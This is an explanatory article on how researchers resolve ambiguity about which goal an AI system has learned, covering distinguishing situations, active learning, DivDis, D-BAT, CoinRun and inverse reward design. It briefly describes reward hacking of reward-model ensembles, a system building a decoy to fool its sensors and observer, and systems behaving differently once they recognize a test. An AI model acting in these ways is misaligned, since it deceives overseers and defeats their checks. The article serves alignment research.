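# Generating situations that reveal which goal an AI system has learned

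## Training data that fit more than one goal

AI systems learn much of what their designers want from examples, such as labelled pictures, demonstrations, and scores for good and bad behaviour. Any finite set of examples fits several possible goals, and a system that has learned the wrong one can still pass every test that resembles the training data. Since about 2014, researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, have worked on a remedy in which they find or build a new situation where the possible goals call for different behaviour. They then ask a person which behaviour is right, or watch which one the system chooses.

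The usual illustration is a parable about tanks, which Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues tell in their 2016 research agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. In their version, the US Army built a neural network to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones, and it did so well after so little training that its makers became suspicious. All the pictures of Soviet tanks had been taken on a sunny day and all the pictures of American tanks on a cloudy one, and the network had learned to sort the pictures by brightness.

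The tank story almost certainly never happened. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects retellings going back to 1992 that contradict one another. In some, the network separates tanks from empty forest, and in others it relies on the angle of the shadows or on how a laboratory developed the film. The story probably began with a remark by the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. In an email reproduced in the post *machine learning and unintended consequences*, Fredkin recalls attending a talk in Los Angeles about half a century earlier and suggesting afterward that the speaker's tank detector had only picked up a difference in the weather. A better-sourced anecdote comes from the computer scientist Tom Dietterich, who told Taylor and colleagues about a classifier in his own laboratory that identified bugs on microscope slides by the size of the bubbles, because the laboratory had made the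 slides for different bugs on different days. The tank story still works as a thought experiment, since the network could not have worked out from the photographs which rule the Army had in mind.

A goal hypothesis is a possible account of what people want from a system, or of what a trained system pursues, that fits the training data. "Tank type" and "brightness" are two examples. Inductive ambiguity occurs when the data fit two or more goal hypotheses that differ on some new case, which is called a distinguishing situation. For a classifier, if two candidate labelling rules f₁ and f₂ agree on every training picture, a distinguishing situation is any picture x with f₁(x) ≠ f₂(x), such as a picture of an American tank in sunshine. Another thousand photographs from the same two days would not resolve the ambiguity, but that one picture would if somebody who knows what the Army wanted labelled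 it.

### When two goals really differ

Agents need a more careful definition. An agent takes actions in sequence, and researchers usually write its goal as a reward function, which assigns a number to each step. The agent tries to maximize its return, the sum of these numbers with later ones discounted by a factor γ below 1. Comparing two reward functions number by number would flag many differences that never affect behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) gives the example of four states with rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4. Subtracting 1 from each and dividing by 3 gives 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Every number changes, but the same behaviour is best under both lists in any environment with those states. The subtraction removes a constant that the agent received whatever it did, and the division only changes the unit, like converting cents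 to dollars.

Potential shaping, a less obvious case, adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function that gives each state a number. The agent in effect gains a state's number on entering and loses it on leaving, so over an endless run the additions sum to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. The agent's actions can't change that total, so the ranking of strategies stays the same. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) state the general rule that ambiguity about the reward does no harm for a given purpose if every reward function compatible with the data yields the same result for that purpose. A search for distinguishing situations should skip such pairs of reward functions, because no situation would tell them apart.

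Other differences between reward functions stay hidden only because of the agent's environment. Skalse and colleagues point out that the reward for an impossible transition can take any value without affecting behaviour. Suppose a robot learns to clean in a house where the cellar door is always shut. A reward function that gives +10 for entering the cellar and one that gives −10 lead to the same behaviour there, but to different behaviour once someone leaves the door open.

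Amin and Singh describe a maze with the same structure. An agent takes the shortest path to a square x from wherever it starts. Perhaps only x has value for it, or perhaps a second square y has a smaller value and the agent passes through y whenever a shortest path to x allows. Both explanations fit the agent's behavior in the first maze, but changing the walls can separate them. If the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, an observer learns that y has value and roughly how much. If an experimenter can change the transitions between states without restriction, the number of experiments needed to determine the reward, apart from its scale and an added constant, grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) similarly finds that two suitably different environments are typically enough. Amin and Singh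 call unlimited freedom to redesign the environment unrealistic, and both results assume that the observed agent already pursues the goal in question.

So for agents an environment E distinguishes two reward functions R₁ and R₂ when the best behaviour under R₁ is poor under R₂. Write V₂(π, E) for the expected return of a strategy π under R₂, and π₁ for a strategy that is optimal under R₁. The quantity of interest is

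max over π of V₂(π, E) − V₂(π₁, E),

that is, the regret of π₁ by the lights of R₂. If several strategies are optimal under R₁, π₁ should be the one among them that does best under R₂, or a mere tie would look like a conflict. The two reward functions also need a common scale, since multiplying R₂ by 100 multiplies the regret by 100 and changes nothing else. The problem is not confined to paper: experimenters have trained agents that stay competent in a new environment while pursuing an unintended goal there, a failure known as goal misgeneralization.

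### Asking about the ambiguous case

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes having the learner itself find such cases. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a training set that labels many observations of happy people "good" and many observations of needless suffering "bad". The simplest rule that fits may be that human-shaped things with happy expressions are valuable, and a powerful system with that rule might build large numbers of smiling animatronics. They therefore asked for methods that identify the dimensions along which the training set gives no information, and that generate queries resembling the earlier data but differing along one of those dimensions. A query is a situation shown to a person, who is asked what they want in it. This person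 is the overseer, and their answers count as correct.

Training data neglects nearly every dimension, so a system that asks about real gaps in the data can still ask many unimportant questions before an important one. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) describes a system that asks its programmers about wind patterns in the first week and differences in elevation in the second. It doesn't ask whether the human-shaped things need brains until long after the programmers have lost interest.

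Taylor and colleagues discussed the problem in 2016 as inductive ambiguity identification and connected it with active learning, a branch of machine learning in which the learner chooses which examples a person should label. An active learner keeps a set of plausible hypotheses and requests labels that will eliminate some of them. In the tank case, they write, the learner may synthesize an image of an American tank on a sunny day or, more realistically, pick one from a large collection of unlabelled pictures.

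If all the unlabelled pictures come from the same two days as the training set, selecting from them will never turn up an American tank on a sunny day. Synthesizing pictures avoids that limit, but it can also produce pictures of things that could never occur. Image generators have improved enormously since 2016, so drawing the tank is now easier than knowing that it is the picture to draw. A learner that has considered only brightness will ask about pictures of intermediate brightness to find the exact threshold, even though nobody intended brightness to be the rule.

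A learner can also wait for an ambiguous case to arrive and ask then. The best-understood version is KWIK learning, short for "knows what it knows". *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) sets it up as a game. An adversary picks the true hypothesis h\* from a set H that the learner is given, then presents inputs one at a time, in the order hardest for the learner. For each input, the learner either gives an answer or outputs ⊥, meaning "I don't know", in which case it receives the correct label. A single answer more than ε from the truth loses the game. A successful learner keeps the probability of losing below some small δ and outputs ⊥ no more often than a bound set in advance.

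When H is finite and the labels are reliable, the learner can keep every hypothesis that fits all the labels so far. For each new input, it computes what each remaining hypothesis predicts. If they all agree, it gives that answer. Otherwise, it requests the label and discards the hypotheses that the label contradicts. Each request eliminates at least one hypothesis, so the learner makes at most |H| − 1 requests. If "tank type" and "brightness" are the only candidates, one request is enough. Li and colleagues give the example of a bar with n regulars, one of whom starts fights while another prevents them. Ten regulars can form 1,024 different groups, but there are only 90 ways to assign the two roles, so a learner can predict fights without error after at most 89 requests.

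The guarantee is attractive for safety because it allows no errors and does not require future inputs to resemble past ones. But it can require a very large number of questions. To learn a rule of the form "A and B and C" over n yes-or-no features, a learner that is allowed errors can guess "no" whenever it is unsure and will make at most n + 1 of them. A KWIK learner may need on the order of 2^(n/2) questions, which for 40 features is about a million. Inconsistent answers increase the number further. If the overseer says "yes" to a situation only some of the time, the bound of Li and colleagues for estimating that frequency to within five percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence, is about 740 answers about that one situation.

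The more serious weakness is the assumption that h\* is in H. Suppose the learner considers "brightness" and "sharpness of shadows" but never "tank type". Under both hypotheses, an American tank in sunlight is labelled Soviet. Because they agree, the learner confidently gives the wrong answer and doesn't ask the overseer. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a talk on the same agenda, treats this as one of the main problems with KWIK, because the real world is too big to be one of a system's hypotheses. The talk sketches a weaker assumption, under which the learner's prior Q over labelling rules may be wrong, provided that Q(f) ≥ P(f)/k for every rule f, where P is the unknown correct prior and k is a constant. Early results under that assumption were encouraging for some tasks, but the learner must still give the right rule some weight from the start, so obtaining the hypotheses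 is a problem in its own right.

### Why waiting is not enough

A learner that waits for an ambiguity to come up before asking about it can't control when that happens. With photographs in an office, asking then causes a delay of a few minutes. In a fast-moving vehicle, the overseer may not have time to answer, and stopping to ask may itself cause harm.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study what an agent can achieve by waiting for help when one mistake is irreparable. By the usual standard in learning theory, an agent succeeds if its average number of errors per round goes to zero. A hundred errors in 10,000 rounds looks good by that standard, but if each error carries a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 0.6 per cent. Plaut and colleagues therefore score an agent by the product, over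 all rounds, of its chances of avoiding catastrophe, and compare it with a mentor whom the agent can consult. They show that, in general, an agent that consults the mentor less and less often is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor would certainly have been able to avoid it.

They also prove a positive result, which is the best argument for waiting. If the mentor's policy belongs to a class that could be learned in the absence of catastrophic risk, and if similar situations permit similar actions, then the agent's extra risk and its rate of asking both shrink towards zero. Formally, using the mentor's action for situation x′ in situation x reduces safety by at most L‖x − x′‖, a constant times the distance between the two. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) builds on the same idea. Its agent follows the ordinary algorithm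 when the current state is close to relevant earlier queries, and otherwise asks. These guarantees depend on a mentor who is available whenever the agent asks, and on a description of the world in which similar situations never need opposite treatment. The second condition is hard to meet in situations that distinguish between goals, since an American tank in sunshine looks much like a Soviet tank in sunshine but may need the opposite treatment.

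Waiting for a case that separates the goals fails altogether when the system itself creates that case. Taylor and colleagues imagine training a system to put food in a room, with a camera, a scale and a human observer supplying the labels. The data fit "put food in the room" and "make the camera, the scale and the observer register food" equally well. A decoy that has the right weight and looks like a sandwich from the camera's and the observer's angles would separate these goals. Nobody will come across that decoy by chance. It appears when a system is capable enough to make one, and the observer then records a success. Someone who builds the decoy beforehand knows what it is and can label it correctly without risk.

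Because training data can fit more than one goal, it is useful to deliberately generate situations that distinguish between the candidate goals. The generator may be a search procedure, a simulator or a language model, and the situations it produces must meet four requirements. First, the goal hypotheses must disagree about the situation, so someone needs at least two hypotheses to begin with. Second, the disagreement must matter, or the overseer will waste weeks on trivial differences. Third, the situation must be realistic, because a label for a scene that could never occur is of little use for judging real cases, and a system that recognizes an artificial test may behave differently in it. Fourth, someone must be able to label the situation correctly. For example, a decoy that fools the observer is useless as a query unless the overseer has information that the observer and the sensors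 lack.

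## Obtaining the rival goal hypotheses

Training two networks on the same data and looking for inputs on which they differ would probably not yield two goal hypotheses from the tank photographs. Both networks would sort by brightness, so they would agree about an American tank in sunshine and both be wrong. Machine learning researchers call such a group of networks an ensemble, and they commonly treat disagreement among its members as a sign of uncertainty.

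### Why separately trained networks agree

Training tends to make a neural network rely on the simplest feature that predicts the labels. This tendency, called simplicity bias, affects every network in an ensemble, whatever random weights it starts from. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) tested its effect on ensembles in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, using an artificial data set. A single threshold on one coordinate separated the two classes, but imperfectly because of noise. Other coordinates predicted the class better but required a more complicated rule, because the classes alternated along them in seven bands. Every network relied on the noisy coordinate alone and misclassified the same points, so combining their answers corrected none of these errors. Ensembles did help somewhat on another data set, whose features were all equally simple.

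Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, proved a version of this for small networks. If a single straight cut separates the classes, the network depends mainly on the direction of that cut, even if the data contain many other useful features. They counter this by training networks one after another, each on features that the earlier ones left unused.

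Reward models, which learn from people's comparisons of answers and then score a language model's answers during its training, have the same problem. The language model can learn to exploit errors in the scores, which researchers call reward hacking. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reduced reward hacking by scoring answers with several reward models. This worked better when the models differed from the start of pretraining than when they differed only in fine-tuning. Some hacks survived because every model in the ensemble made similar errors. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar result with a group of language models as evaluators. Late in training, the group's reward kept rising while the trained model's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell. Agreement among all the models in an ordinary ensemble is therefore weak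 evidence about the goal.

### DivDis

If networks don't disagree by chance, they can be trained to. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) introduces a method for this called DivDis. In the paper's running example, a classifier learns to tell cows from camels using labelled pictures that show every cow on grass and every camel on sand, so both the animal and the background fit the labels. DivDis also needs unlabelled target data, meaning pictures from the setting where the classifier will be used, and some of these show cows on sand.

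A single network processes each picture, and several small output layers, called heads, each turn the result into an answer. Training rewards every head for accuracy on the labelled pictures. It also penalizes each pair of heads for the mutual information between their answers on the unlabelled pictures:

I(ŷᵢ; ŷⱼ) = Σ p(ŷᵢ, ŷⱼ) log [ p(ŷᵢ, ŷⱼ) / (p(ŷᵢ) p(ŷⱼ)) ]

Here ŷᵢ is the answer of head i, p(ŷᵢ, ŷⱼ) is the frequency of a particular pair of answers, and the sum runs over all possible pairs. The penalty is zero when one head's answer doesn't help predict the other's. Suppose two heads each answer "cow" for half of the unlabelled pictures. The penalty is log 2, or about 0.69, if they always agree or always give opposite answers, and zero if they agree on a random half of the pictures.

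Lee and colleagues train the heads to be statistically independent, which pushes them towards different features. They don't simply reward opposite answers, because a head that reverses another head's answer on every unlabelled picture disagrees with it completely but still depends on the same feature. An optional third term keeps a head from giving the same answer to every unlabelled picture, which would also make it independent of the others. The full training loss is the error on labelled data plus weighted sums of the two penalties.

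The second stage picks a head. For each unlabelled picture x, DivDis adds up the differences |fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x)| between the heads' predictions. It then obtains labels for the few pictures with the highest totals and keeps the head that is most accurate on them. In the example, one labelled picture of a cow in the desert is enough to choose the head.

The main tests used data in which the shortcut predicted the label perfectly. One test used a version of Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures, in which every water bird appeared over water and every land bird over land. Lee and colleagues measured each classifier's accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird and background it handled worst. DivDis scored 82.4 per cent, and an ordinary ensemble of two networks scored 34.8 per cent. Adding the label-based selection to the ordinary ensemble raised its score only to 36.0 per cent, because neither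 of its networks performed well.

In these perfectly correlated settings, DivDis with 4 target labels outperformed two fine-tuning methods that used 128. One added the labelled target examples to the training set, and the other retrained only the network's last layer on a balanced set of them. Both used the labels to teach a feature, whereas DivDis had already learned the candidate features and used the labels only to choose between them. The advantage is smaller or absent when the shortcut does not perfectly predict the label. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, with both methods tuned for worst-group accuracy, DivDis reached 55.0 per cent accuracy in the worst group and an earlier method that trains a single classifier reached 81.1 per cent.

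### D-BAT

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, arrived at a related method, D-BAT, which trains separate models one after another. The first model, h₁, learns from the labelled data in the normal way and usually picks up the shortcut. The second, h₂, has to fit the same labels while paying a penalty for agreeing with h₁ on the unlabelled data. For a yes-or-no task the penalty on an unlabelled input is

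−log( p₁(no) p₂(yes) + p₁(yes) p₂(no) ),

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two models assign. The expression inside the logarithm is the chance that the models give different answers. If h₁ is certain of "yes", the penalty becomes −log p₂(no), which is zero when h₂ is certain of "no" and grows without limit as h₂ comes round to "yes". So D-BAT asks for opposition on every unlabelled input, while DivDis is satisfied with independence.

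On handwritten digits whose colour perfectly predicted the digit in training, a normally trained model got 12.3 per cent right once the colours were random, while the better of the two D-BAT models got 90.2 per cent. D-BAT also worked when the unlabelled data showed different digits. When Pagliardini and colleagues limited the task to the digits 0 to 4 and used the digits 5 to 9 in random colours as unlabelled data, D-BAT got 90.1 per cent, against 27.1 for normal training. But different unlabelled data worked less well on a harder task, which paired digits with photographs of cars and trucks and on which guessing gives 50 per cent. D-BAT's score fell from 73.3 to 58.0 per cent when the unlabelled photographs showed other things, such as frogs and cats.

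Pagliardini and colleagues also describe a way the method can fail. If the unlabelled data differ from the labelled data in some obvious way, h₂ can learn to detect that difference and reverse the shortcut's answer whenever the difference is present. It then meets both requirements without learning any new feature of the task.

### Hypotheses that depend on the cases they should find

Both methods are circular, because they rely on unlabelled data that already separates the rival features. DivDis finds "animal" as an alternative to "background" because somebody has already collected pictures of cows on sand. Lee and colleagues say that they use unlabelled data without the perfect correlation to make the problem tractable. The proof that D-BAT finds a different feature also requires unlabelled data in which the features occur in new combinations. For the tank detector, the unlabelled pictures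 would have to include some of American tanks in sunshine, real or synthesized. DivDis could then pick out those pictures for labelling, which is useful when they are a few among thousands. If there were no such pictures, DivDis could not have shown that the Army needed to take them.

How much this matters depends on the share of unlabelled examples on which the shortcut and the intended rule give different answers. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) varied this share in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* while holding the training data fixed. They define a "spurious ratio" r as the proportion of examples on which the two rules agree, so the share on which they differ is 1 − r. To compare the penalties fairly, they also built DivDis-Seq, a version of DivDis that trains its hypotheses in sequence, as D-BAT does.

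Their simplest case is a square in which the intended rule assigns class 1 to the right half and the shortcut assigns it to the bottom half. The labelled points lie in the top-left and bottom-right quarters, where the rules agree. If all the unlabelled points lie in the other two quarters, the rules disagree on every one of them. D-BAT trains its second model to disagree with the shortcut on these points, so it recovers the intended rule exactly. DivDis-Seq trains its second model to be independent of the shortcut, which produces a diagonal boundary that agrees with the shortcut on half of the unlabelled points and misclassifies them. If the unlabelled points instead cover the whole square evenly, DivDis-Seq recovers the intended rule, because that rule agrees with the shortcut in exactly two of the four quarters. D-BAT's second model is then driven to the reverse of the shortcut everywhere,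 including the quarters where the labels contradict that reversed rule.

Benoit and colleagues found the same pattern in images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck. D-BAT did best when all the unlabelled images separated the rules, and DivDis and DivDis-Seq when half did. Away from its best share, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points. All the methods approached guessing as the separating share went to zero, and adjusting the strength of the penalty didn't make up the loss. The effect was milder on celebrity photographs, where the task was to identify hair colour and gender was the shortcut:

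| Unlabelled photographs that separate the rules | D-BAT accuracy | DivDis-Seq accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 84.6% | 84.8% |
| Half | 82.8% | 86.1% |
| None | 74.6% | 73.2% |

Aiming for each method's best separating share is hard because nobody can measure the share without knowing the intended rule. Benoit and colleagues suggest estimating it and mixing the two penalties accordingly, but estimating it requires labels. The drop towards chance performance matters more for high-stakes uses. Situations where a wrong goal leads to disaster are rare in ordinary data, so the separating share for those goals will be close to zero.

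Training more hypotheses didn't help in these experiments. D-BAT scored 57.1 per cent on the perfectly correlated Waterbirds data with either two or five hypotheses, and DivDis got worse with as many as 64. Benoit and colleagues explain that a flexible network can fit the training labels and still label the new inputs in any way, so there are 2ⁿ possible labellings of n new yes-or-no cases. They prove that 2n − 1 hypotheses can differ from one another on at least half of the cases while none is right on more than half. With 128 new pictures, 255 diverse hypotheses can therefore all do no better than chance.

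DivDis and D-BAT succeed when the network's bias makes the intended rule one of the simplest alternatives. Benoit and colleagues found that using the second-best combination of architecture and pretraining instead of the best lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points, and that no combination was best on both data sets. The best choice also depends on the unlabelled data. Changing only those data lowered D-BAT's accuracy from 89.2 to 55.4 per cent with a simple network but raised it from 56.7 to 77.0 per cent with a larger image network.

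### Two goals for an agent: ACE and CoinRun

The experiments so far concern classifiers. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to an agent in a simple platform game. In the training levels the coin is always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go to the right" earn the same reward. They trained a standard agent on 100,000 such levels and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. It collected the coin in 59.13 per cent of the test levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline that only moved and jumped to the right. The standard agent therefore probably collected most of its coins only because they lay in its path. In one level, the standard agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin behind it.

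Their alternative uses ACE, short for Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation. An agent explored 50 levels with displaced coins, without reward, and saved images from the first 50 steps of each. ACE compared these with rewarded and unrewarded images from training and produced two candidate reward functions, one for the coin and one for the right-hand end. In one version, the agent pursued the average of the two and collected the coin in 65.42 per cent of test levels. In the other, a person saw one high-scoring image for each candidate and chose the coin. After this single choice, the agent trained for a further 100,000 steps with the chosen reward function and collected the coin in 71.70 per cent.

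The result is encouraging because one answer from a person was enough to choose a goal for the agent. But the experimenters supplied the 50 levels in which the goals called for different behavior, so ACE did not have to find or build any. The agent also practised on displaced-coin levels, unlike the standard agent, and some of the gain may come from that practice. Aligned AI, the company that owns ACE, reported the test itself and keeps the algorithm proprietary, so outsiders can't examine how it produced exactly the right two candidate goals. *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it's achieved a major breakthrough* (Kahn, 2023) reports that a patent was pending and that Armstrong saw good progress with half as many examples.

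### Goals that people state

Hypotheses can also come from the reward function a designer has written. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats this function as evidence about the intended one. A designer usually checks a reward function in a few environments she has in mind, and good behaviour there shows only that it works in those environments.

Their example is a robot that should reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. The designer's training map contains no lava, and her reward function ignores it. Write w̃ for the weights she states, w\* for the weights she intends, M̃ for the training environment, and φ for a list that counts how much of each terrain a route crosses. The method assumes that she probably chose weights that lead to good behaviour in M̃:

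P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) ∝ exp( β E[w\* · φ] ).

The expectation is over the routes a robot would take in M̃ if it optimized w̃, and β measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards. Bayes' rule then yields a probability for each possible w\*, given the w̃ she wrote.

No route in the training map crosses lava, so the lava count is zero whatever weights the designer states. The lava weight therefore drops out of the formula, and her choice provides no evidence about it. Unless the starting assumptions link lava to other terrain, the weight's probability distribution does not change, and "lava is harmless" and "lava is terrible" both remain possible. A robot that plans cautiously over these candidates goes round the lava, while one that takes the stated reward literally drives through it.

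Inverse reward design partly escapes the circularity of DivDis and D-BAT because it derives the rival hypotheses from gaps in the training environment and needs no sample of lava beforehand. However, it does need a description of the environment that can distinguish lava from other terrain. The robot avoided lava both in the easier tests, where it had a ready-made lava indicator, and in the harder ones, where it had only raw observations whose values differed by terrain. If a decoy sandwich gave every sensor the same readings as a real one, the method would have no difference from which to derive rival hypotheses.

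A designer can also state several goals. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has her write a reward function for each training environment, without worrying whether it works in the others. The method treats these functions as independent evidence and multiplies their likelihoods, so an environment with lava can determine the weight on lava while another determines the weight on grass.

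Reasons given for a preference are another source. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026), some comparisons between two robot behaviours come with a plain-language explanation of why one is better. With reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons, the reward model reached 0.783 accuracy on a task outside its training data, against 0.540 for a standard model without reasons. An explanation can rule out a shortcut that the choice alone leaves open, even when no example separates the shortcut from the intended goal.

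A person or a language model could also list the goals that fit a data set. For the tanks, the list could reasonably include "brightness", "shadows" and "tank type". It is an open question how often such a list contains the intended goal. Evaluator models share errors, which suggests that different language models might overlook the same goals, so asking several of them may not help much.

*Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025) keeps a trained network fixed and derives many reward heads from its internal features, using the variety in human comparisons to capture the different things people value in an answer. These heads could serve as rival hypotheses, but they can only use features the fixed network has kept. Pagliardini and colleagues made the same objection to an earlier method for classifiers, noting that no head can recover a feature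 the network has already discarded because of simplicity bias.

### When the intended goal is missing

Each of these sources can omit the goal that people have in mind. Inverse reward design assumes that the true reward lies in the space of rewards it considers, much as KWIK learning assumes that its set contains a correct hypothesis. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) requires only a space over which Bayesian inference is feasible, but this still gives no probability to a reward outside that space. Similarly, Benoit and colleagues note that if the first stage of DivDis or D-BAT misses the intended rule, choosing among the hypotheses afterwards cannot recover it.

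Sometimes no single hypothesis could be right. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tested reward learners that choose queries by looking for disagreement. This often worked well when the answers were simulated from one consistent reward function, but when they came from a crowd of real people, no learner did better by choosing its queries than by asking at random. The paper's likely explanation is that the crowd's answers reflected several different preferences, which the algorithms had trouble representing.

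Suppose the designers of the CoinRun agent had wanted it to collect the coin without touching a fragile object. In some level, an agent pursuing either "get the coin" or "go to the right" might run straight through the object. A search for levels where the two goals lead to different behavior would give that level the lowest possible score, even though it is the one the designers most need to see.

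The answers to queries may not reveal the omission either. When two hypotheses give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, any reply agrees with one of them, so a single reply can never refute both. Several replies might, if each hypothesis gets at least one question wrong. But an error that all the hypotheses share shows up only when someone labels a case on which they agree. Random querying includes such cases, which Lee and colleagues count against it because they don't help to choose a head. Even random labels are a weak check on rare errors, though. If the hypotheses are all wrong in one case out of 10,000, a thousand random labels will miss the error about 90 per cent of the time.

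## Scoring and searching inputs for disagreement

DivDis chooses which pictures to ask about by scoring each one on how much the model's heads disagree. Researchers use the term "acquisition function" for a score that ranks situations by how useful a label would be. Two acquisition functions can rank the same situations in opposite orders, so the choice of function matters when an overseer has time to label only a few.

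### Ranking questions by information and by cost

Query by committee, a method from the early 1990s, treats the hypotheses that fit the data as a committee. Each hypothesis votes on each new case, and the learner asks about the case that splits the vote most evenly. Expected information gain also takes account of how probable each hypothesis is. It measures uncertainty by the entropy H(h) = −Σ p(h) log₂ p(h), which is 0 bits when one hypothesis is certain and 1 bit when two are equally likely. The gain from asking about a situation x is the expected fall in entropy:

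IG(x) = H(h) − Σ p(y | x) H(h | x, y).

The sum runs over the possible answers y, and H(h | x, y) is the entropy that remains after the overseer gives answer y.

Suppose a household robot has watched people tidy floors, and three goals fit what it saw. "Throw away everything on the floor" has probability 0.6, "throw away everything except toys" has 0.3, and "throw away everything except toys and papers" has 0.1. The entropy of this distribution is 1.295 bits. The robot then finds a toy and a sheet of paper. If it asks about the toy, the overseer will say to throw it away with probability 0.6, which leaves one goal and zero entropy. She will say to keep it with probability 0.4, which leaves the other two goals at 0.75 and 0.25, with an entropy of 0.811 bits. The expected remaining entropy is 0.325 bits, so asking about the toy gives an expected 0.97 bits of information. The same calculation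 for the paper gives 0.47 bits. A committee vote with one vote per goal would not rank the two questions, because both split the votes two to one.

Value of information also depends on how bad a wrong action would be. It is the expected loss from the best action without the answer, minus the expected loss from the best action with it. Suppose a mistake with the toy has a loss of 1 and a mistake with the paper has a loss of 100. If the robot acts on the more likely answer, it throws both away.

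| Object | Chance that throwing it away is right | Information in the answer | Cost of a mistake | Expected loss without asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy | 0.6 | 0.97 bits | 1 | 0.4 |
| Paper | 0.9 | 0.47 bits | 100 | 10 |

A reliable answer removes the whole loss, so the question about the paper is worth 25 times as much, although it carries half the information.

The gap is even wider if the robot has to deal with both objects and can ask only one question. An answer about the toy never changes what the robot does with the paper. Even if the overseer wants toys kept, the goal that protects papers has a probability of only 0.25, so the robot still throws the paper away. Asking about the toy lowers the total expected loss from 10.4 to 10, while asking about the paper lowers it to 0.3.

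These figures assume that either mistake with the paper causes a loss of 100, but keeping a worthless sheet does very little harm. If that loss is 1 instead, the robot can keep every sheet at an expected loss of 0.9, and asking reduces the expected loss by only 0.9. Like the robot that drives round the lava, it has a cautious action that does little harm, so it hardly needs to ask. Questions are most valuable when every available action could be a serious mistake.

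### Trivial questions

Query by committee and information gain give high scores to disagreement regardless of whether anyone cares about its subject. In the system Soares imagines, a question about the wind can yield as many bits of information as a question about brains, so the system may ask about brains weeks too late.

Yudkowsky, a co-author of the 2016 agenda, describes a related failure in a detector whose training pictures show tanks only in sunshine. The detector has learned to recognize brightness instead of tanks, and it asks the user to label fields of random pixels at intermediate brightness. The user doesn't know the purpose of these questions and truthfully answers that none of the images shows a tank. The detector then learns that a picture must be very bright to count as a tank.

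Soares's system fails because it ranks the right question too low, whereas Yudkowsky's detector fails because it has no hypothesis about tanks. Suppose the detector had given "tanks" a probability of 5 per cent and split the rest equally among 1,024 brightness thresholds. Ranking questions by information gain would still have put brightness first, since a question that halves the thresholds yields about one bit and a picture of a tank under cloud only 0.29. But each "no" to a brightness question would have ruled out half the remaining thresholds without counting against "tanks". After five such answers, the probability of "tanks" would have risen to about 63 per cent. The trivial questions would therefore have wasted the overseer's time without misleading the learner.

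Soares hopes for a compact criterion that picks out the ambiguities that matter, and suggests studying how people learn concepts from a few examples. A child shown three horses of different breeds takes "horse" to cover all horses. The examples also fit "all animals", but three animals picked at random would rarely all be horses. "All horses except Clydesdales" fits too, but words seldom have such meanings. A learner with similar expectations would think it unlikely that people rate outcomes by wind speed, so it would have little reason to ask about it.

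Soares also notes that a system with a good enough model of people may already have the data to infer that they care more about brains than about breezes. The difficulty is getting it to use that knowledge in the right way. If the system is still learning who its overseers are and what counts as their wanting something, its model of them depends on inferences that may be ambiguous in the same way.

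Soares quotes an observation by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that suggests a different criterion. A system that optimizes a goal depending on only some of the variables will often push the others to extreme values. This suggests asking about whatever the system's plans would change most. A plan to maximize the number of smiling human-shaped things would make them tiny and leave out their brains, but would have no particular effect on the wind. The check doesn't require knowing the true goal, but it does require a model that contains the relevant variables. Soares gives an example in which people would have left some of these out. An evolutionary search for an oscillating circuit turned the tracks on its circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby machines. A simulation with only the features that people thought relevant would have produced an ordinary oscillator.

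### Whether a cost estimate presupposes the goal

The robot example assumed losses of 1 and 100, but a robot that doesn't know what people want can't look up how bad its mistakes would be for them. It can calculate the loss under each hypothesis, such as how bad throwing away a paper would be if the goal that protects papers were correct. Averaging these losses over the hypotheses gives an expected loss without anyone knowing which hypothesis is true. Regret, which can score whole environments, also depends on evaluating behavior under each hypothesis.

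Like regret, this calculation needs a common scale, which the data don't supply. Suppose a hypothesis with a probability of one in a thousand sets the loss from the wrong wind speed at 100,000. The expected loss is then 100, ten times the expected loss for the paper, and the robot goes back to asking about the wind. Somebody has to limit the loss each hypothesis can assign, which requires a judgement about what people could plausibly care about.

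Estimating how bad a mistake would be therefore requires some knowledge of the goal, but far less than all of it. People don't need a rule for every case to know that a passport is hard to replace or that a fast car can kill. A rough list of irreversible harms might be enough to put questions about papers ahead of questions about toys, though it would help less with harms nobody has thought of.

### Solvers that find distinguishing inputs

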